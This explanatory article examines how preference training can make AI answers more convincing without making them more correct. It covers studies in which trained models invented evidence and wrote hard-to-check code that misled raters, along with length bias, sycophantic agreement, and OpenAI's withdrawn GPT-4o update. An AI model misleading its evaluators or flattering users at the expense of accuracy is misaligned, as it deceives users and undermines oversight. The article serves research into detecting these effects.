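Trivia questions usually have one right answer, so this result is weak evidence about creative work, where a user can ask for ten different plots in a single response. One could test whether such a request restores the variety that training removed by comparing the ten plots with ten separate samples from the SFT model and rating both sets for quality and variety. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the SFT model may be the better choice for tasks that depend on variety, such as writing stories or searching for prompts that make a model misbehave.

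## When raters approve more but the answers are no better

Preference training can also fail at the thing raters are there to judge. After training, they may approve of more answers even though no more of the answers are right. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve:

approval = c · t + (1 − c) · f

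Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of those and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of them, overall approval rises to 70% while accuracy stays the same. The raters now misjudge 40% of the answers instead of 30%.

Checking a claim takes time, but a rater can see at a glance whether an answer is long, neatly laid out, confident or in agreement with the user. Good answers often have these features, so raters rely on them, and a reward model trained on the raters' choices learns the same shortcuts. For example, raters can't tell whether an answer's citations are real without checking them, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes checking as the laborious step that preference pipelines skip. This is a kind of over-optimisation in which the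 raters share the reward model's error, so new ratings from the same people may not expose it.

### Three minutes to check an answer

The best-known experiment on this is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem. Both models went through SFT and then PPO.

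For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

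Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each reading answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in that time. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The raters did not know which version of the model had produced each answer.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Raters' error rate, before / after, % | Wrong answers approved, before / after, % |
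|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 / 58.5 | 41.0 / 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8 / 48.2 | 46.7 / 70.2 |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3 / 45.7 | 29.6 / 47.9 |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions the model failed. In the first row, raters judging the trained model did worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

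The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself mid-argument. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs with fewer helper functions, so raters tended to test the code instead of reading it. Its wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote, while the earlier model's usually failed the first one.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled raters far less often. The problem therefore seems to be the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

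### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and published their criticism as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't tell whether it was. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

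They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer Llama model, written-out reasoning and enough of the passage for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on having enough of the passage.

Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that many developers cut long inputs. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text. That is reasonable to study, but the 2024 paper had presented the set-up as standard practice and, according to Chandna and colleagues, mentioned neither restriction.

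The criticism is weaker for programming. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also did not repeat the human study, so the remaining wrong answers in their corrected run may still have become more convincing.

The original experiment shows that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate if its reward can't depend on the truth, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. The corrected run suggests that a reward model trained on general preferences can make answers more accurate when its input includes the relevant text.

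### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on Stack Exchange, and machine-made comparisons of conversations (RLCD). They grouped answers into 20-token ranges of length and compared the reward before and after PPO within each group, so that any remaining gain could not come from a shift to longer answers.

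They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. An automatic judge compared both trained models with the SFT model:

| Preferences | Length before / after PPO, tokens | Reward gain not due to length, % | Win rate with reward model, % | Win rate with length reward, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 / 230 | 2.0 | 58 | 56 |
| RLCD | 59 / 94 | 27.2 | 63 | 64 |
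| Stack Exchange | 203 / 257 | 53.4 | 58 | 59 |

A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons was hardly more useful than a rule that counted tokens. On WebGPT, the reward model matched held-out human choices 61.5% of the time. After Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, agreement fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing.

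But length alone did not determine which answers the judge preferred. The longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. The WebGPT model trained for length did nearly as well as the one trained with the reward model, even though its answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as many. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the model had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length.

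Automatic chat tests such as AlpacaEval now adjust for length by estimating what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. Preference training can still produce a large gain on this measure, as ordinary DPO did in the *LSC-DPO* experiments. The adjustment doesn't correct for a judge's preference for a certain tone or layout, and it doesn't check facts. In *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert quotes the developers of an early Qwen release, who found that DPO improved human preference scores but lowered benchmark scores.

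### Agreement with the user

Raters may also prefer answers that agree with the user. A model is sycophantic if it agrees with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

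To see whether preference data encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's views. They then fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

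When the KL penalty is weak, training can make a model choose the preferred answer almost every time, even if the majority preference for it is as slight as six points. If the agreeable answer is false, the result depends on whether agreement or truthfulness earns the larger reward.

Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test whether the preference model behind Claude 2 scored agreement above accuracy. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because it scored detailed answers higher and the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the error, the persuasive answer usually lost, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

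### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update included several changes, among them an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the causes. In its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

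The update did well on standard tests before the release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and completed the release on 25 April. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI began restoring the old version the next day.

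This is better evidence than a laboratory study would be that approval can mislead a developer in practice. But the ratings came from users judging answers to their own questions, and they have more reason to enjoy agreement than a hired rater judging a stranger's conversation.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Two studies from late 2026 question how much preference training is to blame. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. It then subtracted the share of pairs in which raters preferred the answer that agreed less with the user from the share in which they preferred the one that agreed more. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five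 countries.

Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims, which is not a fault in itself, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that rewarding it could still teach a model to agree in general. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The choice of raters and the instructions they receive may therefore matter a great deal.

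Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models. The tests counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, sided with the user's stated opinion, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

| Test and model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
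|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons answer: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandons answer: Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandons answer: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares opinion: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Shares opinion: Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Shares opinion: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects self-image: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
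| Protects self-image: Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Protects self-image: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after SFT. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, although they noted that a preference model that strongly penalized it should have trained it out.

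These results don't rule out human raters as a source of sycophancy, because much of the preference data for these open models came from comparing strong and weak models' answers, not from asking people what they liked. The SFT answers also came largely from other models, such as GPT-4o, that had already been through preference training. A model trained on those answers may pick up the other models' sycophancy, just as it can pick up their skill at mathematics. The base models' scores are even less certain, because Yang and colleagues had to discard incoherent responses before scoring.

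Sycophancy can also rise without any training. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a user's profile before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

### Truthfulness, bias and privacy

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each went through SFT on the preferred answers, then either PPO or DPO. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, and the models revealed private details from the conversation 12% more often. Toxicity hardly changed. The models agreed with more than 80% of stereotype statements, up from less than 40%. On a test of moral judgement, they overlooked about 40% of wrong actions, down from 57%.

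SFT caused most of the change in truthfulness and bias, while PPO and DPO caused most of the loss of privacy. The raters had no specific instructions to look for any of these, so there was little reason to expect reliable improvement.

The bias and ethics results may both arise because the model learned to say yes more often. The bias test measured the share of stereotypes to which the model answered yes. The ethics test described only wrong actions and asked whether each was immoral, so every no was an error. More yes answers would therefore make a model look both more biased and more ethical, even if nothing else had changed. Li and colleagues suggest sycophancy as an explanation for the bias result. A base model that doesn't answer the question would also count as unbiased, since only a yes raises the score.

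OpenAI reported a rise in truthfulness, not a fall, for GPT-4, a far larger model with different training data. Preference training can evidently raise or lower truthfulness.

### What style is worth, and what better judging can do

An answer can be better without being more correct. A clear explanation, for example, is more useful than an obscure one with the same facts. Lambert objects to critics who dismiss RLHF as "just style transfer", because he thinks style is part of what people value in writing and is closely tied to the information. He attributes the high Chatbot Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 chat models partly to their more enjoyable personality, which he considers a real benefit. But he thinks many developers overdo it and publish chat scores that are obviously meaningless.

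Clarity is a good defence of preference training when an answer's facts are right, but it also makes factual errors easier to believe.

Better judging can narrow the gap between approval and quality. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions and used Claude 2's preference model to choose among them. It chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would still have chosen one about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the samples in those cases corrected the user. Adding a request for truthful answers to the preference model's input also reduced sycophancy, but by much less than a perfect judge would.

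Raters can also get help from models that criticise an answer, write tests for a program or argue the other side. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have seldom tried such aids on subtle, misleading errors, where raters need them most.

### A fair test

To find out whether preference training has improved the answers, researchers need questions with known answers, so that they can score correctness without the raters. Raters should then judge the same answers, and researchers should report c, t and f for every model, because overall approval alone can't distinguish a more accurate model from a more convincing one. Giving some raters a few minutes and others as long as they want would show whether raters approve wrong answers because they are rushed or because they can't recognise the mistakes even with more time.

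Raters should compare answers of similar length when giving preferences. Tests of correctness shouldn't impose a tight word limit, because a model may have to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. One solution is to let every model reason up to the same maximum length and show raters only a short final explanation.

Without a suitable prompt and a rule for when to stop, the base model will do worse than the trained model on both correctness and rater approval. If it has these and gets as many answers right as the trained model, but raters approve of its answers less, training has improved the presentation. If it gets fewer right, the trained model should next be compared with the SFT model, since supervised fine-tuning may already account for the difference.
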